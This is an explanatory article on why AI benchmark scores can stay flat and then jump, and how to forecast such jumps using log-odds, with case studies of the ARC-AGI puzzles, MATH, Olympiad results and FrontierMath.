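# Sudden jumps on hard AI benchmarks, and how to forecast them from slow early trends

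## Benchmark scores, S-curves and what counts as a jump

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems. On some of the hardest benchmarks, the best score stayed near zero for years and then climbed to a high level within months. ARC-AGI, a collection of visual puzzles, had about four nearly flat years before its fast rises. People who plan around AI progress want to predict which slow starts will lead to such jumps, and early scores are often most of the evidence they have. The jumps are surprising partly because scores are measured as percentages.

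### Benchmarks, floors and ceilings

*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) traces the word "benchmark" to land surveying, where a groove cut into a surface held the support for a levelling rod and so gave a fixed point for measuring heights. In AI, a benchmark is a combination of test datasets and a metric that a community of researchers adopts as a shared standard. Each test item pairs an input with the desired output. The metric turns a system's answers into a number, usually the percentage of tasks it solved.

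The frontier score is the best score any system has reached on a benchmark by a given date. It is a running maximum, so a new model can raise it or leave it unchanged, but can't lower it. It describes only the best system at the time, which may be far ahead of the systems most people use.

Every benchmark has a floor and a ceiling, which may not be 0% and 100%. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out that random guessing earns about 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options, while mistakes in the test can keep even a perfect system below 100%. A benchmark can't measure differences in ability below its floor or above its ceiling. Their example is FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI's early language models GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on it, although GPT-2 was much more capable, so a chart of FrontierMath scores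 for those years would show no progress.

Benchmarks also fail to separate the best systems when their scores are all close to the ceiling, which is called saturation. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from stagnation, in which the top models are just as hard to tell apart but their scores are low. Of the 60 benchmarks studied, 29 were rated highly or very highly saturated. The index measures only how tightly the top five scores cluster relative to noise, so this count may include some stagnant benchmarks. Stagnation matters more for forecasting because, as Akhtar and colleagues note, it can end when a new kind of model arrives. Indistinguishable low scores are therefore weak evidence that a task will stay hard.

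### Steady progress on a curved scale

Between floor and ceiling, scores tend to follow an S-shaped path called a logistic curve. The simplest version gives each system one number for its ability and each benchmark one number for its difficulty:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

Here exp(x) is the constant e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. When ability equals difficulty, the exponential is 1 and the score is 50%. When ability is far below difficulty, the exponential is very large and the score is close to zero.

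Suppose a benchmark has difficulty 5, and the best system's ability starts at 0 and rises by one unit a year. In year 0 the gap is −5, so the score is 1/(1 + exp(5)), which is about 1/149.4, or 0.7%. Scores for later years are calculated the same way.

| Year | Ability | Score | Gain on the year before (points) | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.7% | – | −5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.8% | 1.1 | −4 |
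| 2 | 2 | 4.7% | 2.9 | −3 |
| 3 | 3 | 11.9% | 7.2 | −2 |
| 4 | 4 | 26.9% | 15.0 | −1 |
| 5 | 5 | 50.0% | 23.1 | 0 |
| 6 | 6 | 73.1% | 23.1 | 1 |
| 7 | 7 | 88.1% | 15.0 | 2 |

Nothing speeds up in this example, but on an ordinary chart the first three scores sit near the bottom and then the line seems to leap. A straight line through those three scores rises about two points a year and gives a forecast of roughly 15% for year 7, when the score is 88.1%.

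The apparent jump disappears in the last column, which shows the scores as log-odds. For a score p, written as a fraction, the odds are p/(1−p), the ratio of tasks solved to tasks failed. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio, ln(p/(1−p)). Substituting the logistic formula for p leaves only ability minus difficulty. Steady progress along a logistic curve is therefore a straight line in log-odds. The first three points in the table are enough to extend that line exactly to year 7, though real scores never fit a line this well.

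A score of zero has no log-odds, since the logarithm of zero is undefined. If a test's floor is above zero or its ceiling is below 100%, the raw score needs rescaling before it is converted to log-odds. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), a report from a research institute that tracks AI progress, does this for one of its measures by subtracting the guessing rate from the score and dividing by the gap between that rate and the ceiling. On a test with a floor of 25% and a ceiling of 95%, a raw score of 32% becomes 7/70, or 10%.

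Scores can trace an S-curve because a benchmark mixes easier and harder tasks, and better models solve the easy ones first. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) describes this pattern as erosion from the left of the difficulty distribution. If most tasks are of middling difficulty, a weak system solves a few easy ones, a somewhat better system solves many more, and eventually only the hardest remain. The middle of the curve is steeper when the tasks are closer together in difficulty. Ho and colleagues allow for this with a slope, a number that multiplies the gap between ability and difficulty. With a slope of 2 instead of 1, the system in the table would score 1.8% in year 3 and 88.1% in year 6, with its ability still rising by one unit a year. Scores on a benchmark made of very similar tasks can therefore go from near zero to near the maximum quickly, even when ability rises steadily.

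An S-curve fits some benchmark histories better than others. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) fitted several curves to the frontier scores of five benchmarks. A logistic curve fit clearly better than a straight line on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, with an estimated ceiling of 92%. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, it fit only slightly better, with a ceiling of 94%. A straight line fit best on the mathematics tests MATH and GSM8K. On the programming test HumanEval, the best-fitting curve had a ceiling of 104%, which is above the maximum possible score. With only seven to ten data points per benchmark, the shape remains uncertain. The middle of a logistic curve is also nearly straight, so scores with little data from either end can't show whether a logistic curve or a straight line is the better model.

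### Apparent jumps and real breaks

Here, a jump is a rise in the frontier score, within about a year, that is much larger than the earlier trend implied. The earlier trend is the one you would get by extending a chart of the percentage scores by eye. This definition describes only the chart, and two quite different histories can produce a jump.

One is the history in the table, where ability grows at a constant rate and the score passes from the flat part of the S-curve to the steep part. This jump is only apparent, because the rate of progress never changes. The other is a real break, which is a change in the rate of progress or a sudden step up in its level. Suppose that in year 3 of the example the yearly gain in ability doubles to two units. The score then goes from 11.9% to 50.0% to 88.1% in two years, where steady progress would have taken four. On a percentage chart the two histories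 look much alike, with a flat start and then a steep climb. In log-odds, steady progress is a straight line, while the real break shows up as a kink at year 3. Both can happen at once, and the most dramatic rise will come from a real break that arrives just as a benchmark nears the steep part of its curve.

Pass/fail scoring can make a jump look more sudden. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that if the underlying quality of a model's answers improves smoothly with scale, but answers get credit only above a threshold, the recorded result flips from 0 to 1 at a single point. Researchers have debated this effect in work on "emergent abilities", skills at which small models do no better than chance and large ones do well. That work plots performance against the size or training of the model, whereas a forecaster plots it against dates. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts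 a 2023 argument by Schaeffer and colleagues that such abilities may be a mirage. If all-or-nothing accuracy is replaced with a smoother measure, such as the probability a model gives to the correct word, the sudden jump becomes a gradual rise.

That argument explains only some cases. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested it on MMLU and C-Eval, a Chinese exam benchmark, using models saved at successive points in their training. Even when two continuous measures replaced accuracy, performance rose sharply only after the model's prediction error on its training text fell below a certain level. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), adds an experiment on how models learn facts, in which sharp transitions between model sizes also remained under smoother scoring. A sudden rise is therefore a reason to check the scoring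 rule, but the rule may well not explain it.

A single benchmark rarely shows whether a break was real, because its difficulty and slope are unknown. Ho and colleagues warn that even several benchmarks saturating in quick succession can mislead for the same reason. They instead estimate a single ability number for each system from many benchmarks together, and use it to predict the system's score on each one. They fitted the logistic formula, including a slope for each benchmark, to 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Hard tests distinguish the strong systems and easy tests the weak ones, so the combined scale covers a wider range than any single test could. But the scale depends on modelling assumptions. *General capability*, a forum post on the limits of such measures, argues that these assumptions determine what counts as an equal step on the scale, much as they do for IQ.

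Progress on these scales does seem to have sped up in 2024. Ho and colleagues found that frontier ability rose by 0.352 units a year until April 2024 and by 0.689 units a year afterwards, which is 1.95 times as fast. However, their method also detected an acceleration in simulated data that had none, on average 38% of the time. Epoch AI's report provides stronger support. It compared eight candidate curves by how well each predicted later data, and found acceleration in three of its four measures: a general capability index, an index of mathematics tests, and the time horizon of the evaluation organisation METR (the length of task, in human working time, that a system completes half the time).

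Separate trend lines for reasoning models and all other models fit those three measures best. A reasoning model is a language model trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs, to write out long chains of intermediate steps before it answers. Such models use far more test-time compute, the computation used to answer a task rather than to train the system. On Epoch AI's measures, they brought a one-time jump in scores, followed by a trend roughly two to three times as steep. More recent Epoch AI figures show the frontier of its general index rising 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models.

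It is less clear how general the break was and what caused it. The fourth measure, built from a coding test called WeirdML that allows five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, although it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The three that did accelerate rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically, giving reinforcement learning the most feedback to train on. The dates of the breaks also differ. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* places the break in its index in April 2024 and the one in METR's time horizon in October. A LessWrong post, *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, puts the start of METR's faster trend in February or March, months before the first reasoning model, and finds several non-reasoning models already on it. Reasoning models probably explain much of the acceleration,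 but are unlikely to explain all of it.

### Scores that move without the model

A benchmark score can rise without the model becoming more able in general, because the score also depends on the harness, the software around the model during a test that sets its tools, memory and number of attempts. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, distinguishes the agent harness, which lets a model take actions, from the evaluation harness, which runs the tasks and grades the results. Changing either can change the score, so two results on the same benchmark may not be comparable.

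A benchmark is contaminated when a model's training data includes its test tasks or close copies of them. The model's score then partly measures memory. The obvious protection is to keep the test questions private. Akhtar and colleagues found private benchmarks about as saturated as public ones, but only four of the 60 benchmarks they studied were private, which is too few to show much.

### Two ways to forecast

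Trend extrapolation means continuing a line or curve fitted to past scores, without further judgment. Anyone can repeat and check it, but the forecaster still has to choose the curve and the scale, and when scores are near the floor, that choice can determine the forecast. It also assumes that whatever drove past progress will continue at the same pace. Ho and colleagues tested the method in the case least favourable to it, by extending a straight line on their ability scale from September 2024, just as reasoning models arrived. The forecast was slightly too low over the following year.

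Expert expectation is the estimate or probability that informed people give when asked. They may be AI researchers or superforecasters (people with a proven record of accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments). They can consider things that past scores don't reflect, such as a new training method or a laboratory's decision to work on a particular test. But they have little to calibrate their judgment of how large the effect will be, and a long flat stretch on a percentage chart can mislead them as easily as anyone else.

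## The ARC-AGI puzzles: four flat years, then fast rises

ARC-AGI is the best-known case of a slow start that ended in a jump. OpenAI's language models rose from 0% in 2020 to only 5% in 2024, then reached 75.7% by the end of that year. Programs written specifically for the puzzles did better early on, already solving about a fifth of them in 2020. Scores on two harder successors also rose from near zero, each in less than a year.

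### What the puzzles ask for

The AI researcher François Chollet published the puzzles in 2019 as the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, alongside a paper that defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. By then, AI programs had reached superhuman level at games such as Go. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, Chollet attributed such successes to memorization and retrieval and built a test on which they would not help. He later co-founded the foundation (ARC Prize for short), a nonprofit, to run contests on the puzzles and test commercial models on them.

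Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, usually about three. The same unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. A simple rule might be to fill in every closed shape. The test taker has to work out the rule and use it to produce the result for a new grid, with two attempts allowed. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) gives the other details. A grid has at most 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell has one of ten colours. Every task follows a different rule, so solving one helps little with the next. The tasks require no language or facts about the world, only notions that children have by about age four, such as what counts as an object. Two people who tried the original private tasks scored 97% and 98%.

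ARC Prize keeps two sets of tasks out of public view. It tests commercial models on the semi-private set, which requires sending the tasks to the companies' servers and carries some risk of leaking them. It uses the fully private set for contests.

### ARC-AGI-1: two histories on one test

The test became famous for the scores of general-purpose language models. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports scores of 0% for GPT-3 in 2020, near zero for GPT-4, and 5% for GPT-4o in 2024. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, then scored much higher than GPT-4o. ARC Prize later observed that typical reasoning models, which write a single chain of thought (the intermediate steps before an answer), level off at around 30%.

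On 20 December 2024 OpenAI and ARC Prize presented the results of a model now called o3-preview. On 100 semi-private tasks it scored 75.7% with six samples (complete attempts) per task and 87.5% with 1,024. ARC Prize puts the cost at about $26 a task for the smaller run and $4,560 for the larger one. It had paid people roughly $5 a task. OpenAI had trained the model on 75% of the public training set, and ARC Prize had no version without that training to compare it with.

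On the log-odds scale, language models' progress really did speed up, so the jump was not just the steep part of an S-curve. GPT-3's zero has no log-odds, but half a task out of 100, or 0.5%, is a reasonable stand-in and gives −5.3. GPT-4o's 5% is −2.9, a gain of about 0.6 a year. The next rise, to 75.7%, or 1.1 in log-odds, added four units in less than a year. Even if GPT-3's true rate was as low as 0.01%, the earlier gain was only about 1.6 a year.

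The o3 model that OpenAI released was weaker. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that it scored 41% at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. At the high setting it answered only 37 of the 100 tasks, too few for a score. OpenAI confirmed that this was a different model with less test-time compute, and said the released model was not trained directly on the puzzles. The top score stayed at 87.5%, but for months nobody outside OpenAI could use a system that good.

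Programs built for the contests have a separate history. In a 2020 contest on the data science platform Kaggle, which drew 913 teams, the winner solved about 20% of the private tasks by brute force, trying combinations of hand-written grid operations until one fitted the examples. Chollet estimates that this method could reach up to 50%, a score that language models didn't approach until years later. The best 2024 contest result, 53.5%, came from test-time training, in which a system briefly retrains its neural network on the examples in each puzzle before answering. By the time of the o3 announcement, a large ensemble of Kaggle programs could reach 81% using little computing power.

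| Date | General-purpose language models | Programs built for the contests |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3: 0% | Contest winner: about 20% |
| 2024 | GPT-4o: 5% | Test-time training: 53.5% |
| December 2024 | o3-preview: 75.7% and 87.5% | Ensemble of programs: 81% |
| April 2025 | Released o3: 41% and 53% | |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro: 75% | |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5: 97.5% | |

The two columns come from different hidden task sets, so a gap of a few points between them means little, but the large gaps are meaningful. Before December 2024, the frontier score on ARC-AGI-1 across all systems was never close to zero. The flat line and the 5% score describe only language models that wrote their answers directly, so they don't measure how hard the puzzles were for computers in general. A forecaster who looked only at language models would have missed the best available evidence that the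 task was within reach.

### ARC-AGI-2: from 3% to 85% in nine months

ARC Prize released a second version in March 2025. It has the same format but takes more reasoning steps, with several rules that interact or symbols whose meaning depends on context. People take about 300 seconds on an average task, compared with 30 seconds for the first version. At least two members of the public solved each task.

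Language models again started near zero. The released o3 scored 1.9% and 2.9% in April 2025, and the frontier score was still only 3.0% in May. By November Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached 31%. In December ARC Prize listed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 as the best commercial model, at 37.6% for $2.20 a task. A system that the company Poetiq built on Gemini 3 Pro scored 54% for about $30 a task. Google then reported 84.6% in February 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 92.5% in July.

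Contest programs did not start out ahead on this version. NVARC, the team that won the 2025 contest, scored 24% on the private set at $0.20 a task. That was far cheaper than any commercial model with a similar score, but it was no longer the top score. The hand-written operations and search tricks that had worked on the first version were evidently much less effective on puzzles with interacting rules.

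### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

The third version, launched in March 2026, replaces still puzzles with small turn-based games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid and can press a few keys or click on a cell, but isn't told the rules, the controls or the goal. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine what the player had to learn in earlier ones. There are 25 public games, 55 semi-private and 55 fully private. ARC Prize made the private games harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them, to limit how much practice on the public set would help.

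The score depends on how quickly a player finishes, counted in actions. For each level ARC Prize takes a fairly good human result as the baseline, for example the third-best among five people who finished it. A level that the AI system does not finish scores zero. For a finished level the formula, as *VISTA* (2026), a paper on a system that plays these games, restates it from the official scoring program, is:

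level score = min(1.15, (human actions / AI actions)²)

If a person needs 10 actions and the AI system needs 100, the level score is (10/100)², or 1%. The cap of 1.15 keeps one lucky shortcut from dominating the result. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1 to 5, so the first level is worth 1/15 of the game and the last 1/3. A game's score cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

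The weighting and the square in this rule both hold down early scores. Because of the weighting, a system that plays the first level of every five-level game as well as a person, and then gets stuck, scores only 6.7%. Because of the square, a system that finishes every level with four times the human number of actions scores about 6%. Halving its actions raises the score to 25%, and halving them again raises it to 100%, so moderate, steady gains in efficiency can appear as a jump. ARC Prize also stops a run that uses five times the human number of actions on a level, so a very slow solution scores nothing.

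The best model at launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. A system would get the same score by playing the first level at human pace in about one game in 13 and achieving nothing else. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that a later Anthropic model scored 1.5% at the start of June. On 24 July, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported a score of 30.16% for that model, compared with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On 3 September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI's new model scored 62.7% on the standard harness, which treats all companies' models alike. It scored 99.9% on a second harness that uses OpenAI's own memory features.

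| Date in 2026 | Model | Score, standard harness | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | −5.3 |
| About 1 June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | −4.2 |
| By late July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | −2.5 |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | −0.8 |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 0.5 |

The score tripled from 0.50% in March to 1.5% in June, a gain of about half a unit a month in log-odds, though it looks like no progress on a percentage chart. The gain then sped up to between one and two units a month. Log-odds are only a rough guide here, because the score combines levels finished with actions used.

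Scores depend on the reasoning setting too. On the standard harness, Astra scored 17.5% at low effort, 54.8% at "high" and 62.7% at maximum, while ARC Prize had tested Opus 5 only at "high". Some of the rise from July to September therefore probably reflects a more generous setting. Even the two "high" scores are not exactly comparable, because companies define these settings for themselves.

### Search, or just more computation?

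In Chollet's view, a language model is a store of small programs. A prompt retrieves a matching program and the model runs it, which works for familiar tasks but fails for new ones. To solve a new puzzle, a system has to combine known pieces into a program it has never used. Chollet suggested that o3 does this by searching through possible chains of thought, with a second model judging which ones are promising, somewhat as AlphaZero searches through moves in chess or Go. On this account, o3's score jumped because it had a new ability, and GPT-4 could not have matched it with any amount of extra computing power.

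Chollet said plainly that the mechanism was a guess, and the counts of tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes, do little to support it. He took the tens of millions of tokens that a single task could use as a sign that the model was searching a huge space. But ARC Prize's totals come to about 56,000 tokens per attempt in both the small run and the large one. The large run was expensive because it made 1,024 attempts, not because each attempt explored further. The model may have searched within each attempt, but the totals fit equally well with a model that writes one long chain of reasoning in each attempt and then picks the most common answer.

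Most of the jump was already there at six samples. Going from six samples to 1,024 multiplied the computation by about 170 and added 12 points. Test-time compute helped mainly through long chains of thought, which GPT-4o did not write, and through training that made those chains useful. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that the latest models without such reasoning still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026, after further years of growth in training data and computing power.

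The philosopher Toby Ord called the larger run preposterous. By his count, o3-preview wrote about 43 million words per task, close to the length of the Encyclopaedia Britannica, at a cost of about $30,000, for puzzles that his ten-year-old could solve in about four minutes. He argued that intelligence does not solve a puzzle this way. (The lower figure of $4,560 reflects a later price list for the same amount of text.)

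The rules allow two answers for each test grid, so OpenAI's system had to choose from its 1,024 attempts with no feedback on which were correct. That works only if correct answers come up often or the system can identify them. The number of attempts would be a stronger objection to the result if the system could have guessed until it was right. GPT-3 would probably have failed with any number of attempts.

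The cost also fell quickly. *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025), a forum post, notes that Gemini 3 Pro matched o3-preview's 75% for $0.49 a task, against about $200 for o3-preview. Using ARC Prize's revised figure of $26 for o3-preview, the cost fell about 50-fold instead of 400-fold, still within eleven months. This matters most to forecasters, because a score that only a very expensive run can reach may be cheap a year later. The lower cost does not show whether the cheaper model reasons better or is just more familiar with this kind of puzzle.

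### Refinement loops

Chollet and colleagues claim more broadly that progress in 2025 came from refinement loops. For each task, a refinement loop produces a candidate solution, then repeatedly checks it and uses the result to improve it. ARC puzzles suit this well because a proposed rule can be checked against the worked examples, and a rule that fails to reproduce them is wrong.

Poetiq's system is the cleanest evidence because it did not change the underlying model. Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% on ARC-AGI-2 by itself, at $0.81 a task, and 54% with Poetiq's loop, at $31 a task. The loop and the extra computation together account for the whole 23-point gain. They cannot account for the later rise to 84.6% unless Google built something similar into its own model, as Chollet and colleagues expected companies to do.

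Refinement can also work in very small networks with almost no prior knowledge. CompressARC, a system by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, has 76,000 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). It starts from random values and trains only on the puzzle it is solving, yet it solves 20% of ARC-AGI-1's evaluation tasks and 4% of ARC-AGI-2's. The Tiny Recursive Model, with 7 million parameters, scores 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. Refinement alone seems to solve many of the simpler puzzles, but the harder ones seem to require a capable model as well.

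### Practice on the format

Models may also have improved at ARC puzzles because their developers trained them on ARC puzzles. OpenAI did this openly with o3-preview, and the benchmark's training set exists for that purpose. The released o3, which was not trained directly on the puzzles, scored over 20 points lower. But it also used less computation per task, and OpenAI had tuned it for chat and other products, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from the lack of direct training.

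Keeping the test tasks private does not prevent this kind of practice. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes how a developer could have a model invent new puzzles in the same style, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning. Repeating this millions of times would cover the likely puzzles so densely that few hidden tasks would be new to the model. NVARC's winning contest entry relied heavily on synthetic puzzles like these.

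Chollet and colleagues believe that something similar has happened with commercial models, by accident or on purpose. Their evidence comes from a test of Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version of Google's model that reasons at greater length. ARC Prize presents the grids to models as arrays of digits, and its prompt mentions neither ARC-AGI nor any colours. The model nevertheless wrote in its reasoning that 3 was green and 6 was magenta, the correct colour code for ARC puzzles, so its training data must have included the ARC format.

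This is good evidence that the model had seen ARC puzzles, but only weak evidence of anything more. The public puzzles had been online since 2019, so a large model would very likely have seen them. Knowing that 3 means green does not reveal the rule of a hidden puzzle. Chollet and colleagues say they cannot measure how much the effect adds to scores. Models without reasoning score poorly, which also suggests that exposure to the puzzles is not enough for a high score. However, a developer could have put the synthetic puzzles into the later training that teaches a model to reason.

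### Why ARC-AGI-3 rose so fast

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, there was little material in its format to train on. Models that did well on ARC-AGI-2 scored below 1% on it, which is what one would expect if practice on the format had inflated their earlier scores. But ARC-AGI-3's games also require exploration, memory and the discovery of a goal, which the earlier still puzzles never tested. The low scores alone don't show whether the lack of practice or these new demands caused them.

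Some of the difficulty came from the setup. Before the launch, ARC Prize hired researchers to study three of the public games and build harnesses, which were then tried on the other public games. In a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a harness and 97.1% with one. In another game it scored 0.0% either way. The model could see the grid and use the controls well enough, and in some games it lacked only a hand-made strategy. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported a similar effect from better memory. GPT-5.6 Sol scored three times as high when it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories.

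The standard harness never included the memory features, so they do not explain the rise in scores there. The Decoder reports that ARC Prize attributes Opus 5's lead on that harness to stronger logical reasoning. Opus 5 turned the games into algebraic notation, which ARC Prize's researchers had not seen a model do before. Astra created a compact shorthand for objects, rules and plans, which let it carry more information from one turn to the next. Both observations are consistent with the scores, but they come from reading the models' notes afterward, and nobody has shown that the notation caused the improvement.

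The rise is steep partly because a model's credit for a level tends to go from zero to nearly full in one step. ARC Prize found that once a frontier model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person, though ARC Prize had expected that AI systems might need many more actions than people even in games they solved. Understanding a game's early levels also opens up the later ones, which count for most of the score. If many games need a similar degree of understanding, a model that just reaches it will gain on many of them at once.

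Targeted practice is still possible on ARC-AGI-3 too. People and AI systems had played over a million games by May 2026, when ARC Prize published *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, which describes where the two models went wrong. Any developer could have used that material or generated games in the same style. ARC Prize tries to keep specially prepared systems off its official leaderboard, but it relies largely on what developers choose to disclose about their models' training.

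## Mathematics tests: from MATH to FrontierMath

Mathematics provides a longer series of cases than the ARC puzzles because researchers wrote a harder test each time models mastered one. The tests began with high-school competition problems in 2021 and now include questions that no mathematician had answered. The best score on each of the main benchmarks started below 10%, but the scores then rose in different patterns.

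### MATH and the forecast of 10^35 parameters

*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced a set of 12,500 problems from high-school mathematics competitions. Each problem has one final answer, which a program can check. The best language model solved 6.9%. Six university students tried 20 of the problems in an hour, without a calculator. The one who disliked mathematics got 8 right, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 18.

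Making the models bigger hardly helped. GPT-2 scored 5.4% on MATH with 0.1 billion parameters and 6.9% with 1.5 billion. Hendrycks and colleagues assumed that the score would rise by the same number of points with every tenfold increase in size, and estimated that a score of 40% would take about 10^35 parameters.

The two GPT-2 scores are enough to reproduce that figure. A 15-fold increase in size raised the score by 1.5 points, or about 1.3 points per tenfold increase. At that rate, going from 6.9% to 40% would take 26 more tenfold increases, to about 10^35 parameters. The same calculation in log-odds gives about 10^19 parameters, still tens of millions of times the size of GPT-3. Either way, a forecaster who assumed that models would improve only by getting bigger would have expected almost no progress for decades.

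Fifteen months later, Google's Minerva scored 50.3%, far above what forecasters had predicted for that date. Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues built Minerva from PaLM, Google's general-purpose language model. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) reports results for three sizes of the model, which makes it possible to separate the causes of the rise.

| Parameters | PaLM | Minerva, one answer | Minerva, majority vote |
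|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |

The 2021 extrapolation was roughly right about the effect of model size. The line through the GPT-2 scores gives about 10% for a model with 540 billion parameters, and PaLM, which is that size, scored 8.8%. The match is partly luck, since the GPT-2 models had extra mathematical training and PaLM did not. The extrapolation failed to predict later scores because Google changed something other than size.

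The largest change was the training text. Google trained PaLM further on 38.5 billion tokens of mathematical web pages and scientific papers, cleaned so that the formulas stayed intact. The smallest Minerva, with 8 billion parameters, then beat a PaLM more than 60 times its size. Most of this gain came from better training text, although Hendrycks and colleagues had expected that large gains would need new algorithms.

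Minerva also wrote out its solutions step by step, following four worked examples in its prompt. In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues had found that writing the steps first made models' answers less accurate. PaLM seems to have had the same prompt as Minerva and still scored 8.8%. The steps were therefore of little use to a model trained on too little mathematics, which suggests that a technique that fails on current models may work on later ones.

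Majority voting added the last 17 points. The largest Minerva model answered each problem 64 times, and its most common final answer was graded. This works because wrong answers tend to differ while correct ones agree. On the log-odds scale, the rise from 6.9% to 50.3% is 2.6 units. Ordinary scaling accounts for about 0.3 units, training on mathematical text for 1.7 and voting for 0.7.

Minerva could produce correct solutions to many problems on which voting picked a wrong answer. With 256 attempts per problem, the 62-billion-parameter version reached the right answer at least once on 84.5% of problems. Some of those answers came from faulty reasoning, and Lewkowycz and colleagues put the share solved with correct reasoning above 68%. To check for memorization, they searched the training text and changed the numbers in 20 problems, and found little sign of it. The checks were small, but enough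 memorization to explain a 40-point rise would probably have shown up.

The rest of the increase took more than two years. OpenAI reported that in 2024 GPT-4o solved about 60% of MATH problems and the reasoning model o1 solved about 95%, which saturated the benchmark.

### The Olympiad: silver with help, then gold without it

The International Mathematical Olympiad gives school students six problems over two days, with four and a half hours each day. Contestants must write full proofs, each worth up to seven points, so a correct final answer isn't enough.

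In July 2024 two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together solved four of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. They scored 28 points, a silver-medal score one point short of gold. AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean, a programming language in which software can check every step. Google used a language model to translate about a million problems into Lean, then trained AlphaProof on them by reinforcement learning, using Lean's check of each proof as the reward. AlphaGeometry 2 handled only geometry. For the contest, people translated the problems into formal language by hand, and AlphaProof spent up to three days on the hardest ones it solved, training on variations of each problem. *Nature* published Google DeepMind's paper on the result in November 2025, according to Lean FRO, the nonprofit that develops Lean.

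A year later, Google and OpenAI each announced a score of 35 points, the threshold for gold. Google used an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, which explores several solutions in parallel before settling on one. OpenAI used an experimental reasoning model and credited its result to general-purpose reinforcement learning and more test-time compute. Both systems read the problems in English and wrote their proofs in ordinary prose within the contestants' time limit. The Olympiad's coordinators marked Google's proofs, while OpenAI had three former medallists mark its own.

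The change was larger than the seven-point difference suggests, because the 2025 systems no longer needed the human translators and days of computing used in 2024. As with the contest programs on ARC-AGI-1, specialised systems came close first, and general models then overtook them. A forecaster who dismissed the silver result because of its generous conditions would have missed a good sign of the 2025 results.

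### FrontierMath: a quarter of the problems in six weeks

By late 2024, competition problems were losing their usefulness as a test. That November, Epoch AI published FrontierMath, a set of hundreds of new problems. More than 70 mathematicians helped write them, according to *Thinking Machines* (2025), a survey of AI mathematics. The problems come from fields such as number theory and algebraic geometry, and the harder ones can take a specialist days. Each has a definite answer, often a large number, that a program can check and a solver is unlikely to guess. But a program that checks only the answer gives full credit even when the reasoning is wrong. Lewkowycz and colleagues had found flawed reasoning behind about 30% of Minerva's correct answers at the hardest level of MATH.

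The best models solved less than 2% of FrontierMath at launch. Epoch AI had shown some of the problems to several leading mathematicians. Terence Tao expected them to resist AI for at least several years, and Timothy Gowers thought that getting even one right would be well beyond the systems available then. About six weeks after launch, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved roughly a quarter of the benchmark, in the same presentation as its ARC-AGI result.

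This is weaker evidence against the mathematicians' remarks than it seems, because the benchmark's problems vary widely in difficulty. Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, explained afterwards that about a quarter of the problems were at Olympiad or undergraduate level, half were at graduate level, and a quarter resembled early research. A system could therefore score 25% without solving any of the research problems. The mathematicians were judging the hardest problems, so their remarks were not a forecast for the whole benchmark.

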